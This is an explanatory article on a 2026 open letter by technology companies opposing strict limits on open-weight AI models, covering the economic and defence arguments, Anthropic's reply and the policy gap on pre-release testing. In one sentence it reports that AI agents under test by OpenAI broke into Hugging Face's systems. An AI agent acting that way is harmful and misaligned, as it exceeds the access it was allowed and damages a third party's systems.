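On 24 July 2026, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, published an open letter asking the US government not to over-restrict open-weight models (Lichtenberg, 2026, in Fortune). Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which includes the letter's full text.

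Much of the letter is about economics. Open weights let a small company or a university build on an advanced model without paying to train one, and let customers keep their data and change suppliers. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks. They also think outside researchers will find and fix more weaknesses in a model they can inspect, and that relying on a few hosted models creates single points of failure.

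In an example from that same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated. He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences, and that the industry shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities.

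Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter in a statement the company published. He denied that Anthropic had ever wanted to ban open weights and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years. He wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, hosted or open, before release.

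Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, and Anthropic sells access to hosted ones.

The signatories' argument about defence is most convincing for cybersecurity, where a company can use a model to find and repair flaws in its own software. A hospital or power company may also have good reasons not to send details of its network to an outside provider. But defenders benefit most if they get a capability before attackers do, and publishing weights gives it to both at once. Security researchers told NPR that companies using the best hosted models to find and patch flaws may still have an advantage over attackers who rely on open-weight ones. Giving defenders hosted access a few months before the weights are published would preserve some of that advantage. A few months is far too short for this to help much in biology.

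The letter also asks for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". With open weights, demonstrating a harm after release is too late, so it has to be done beforehand by testing a modified copy. Government reviews in the United States don't yet provide this testing. The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House framework covers the cyber risks of certain hosted models, but apparently not those of open ones.
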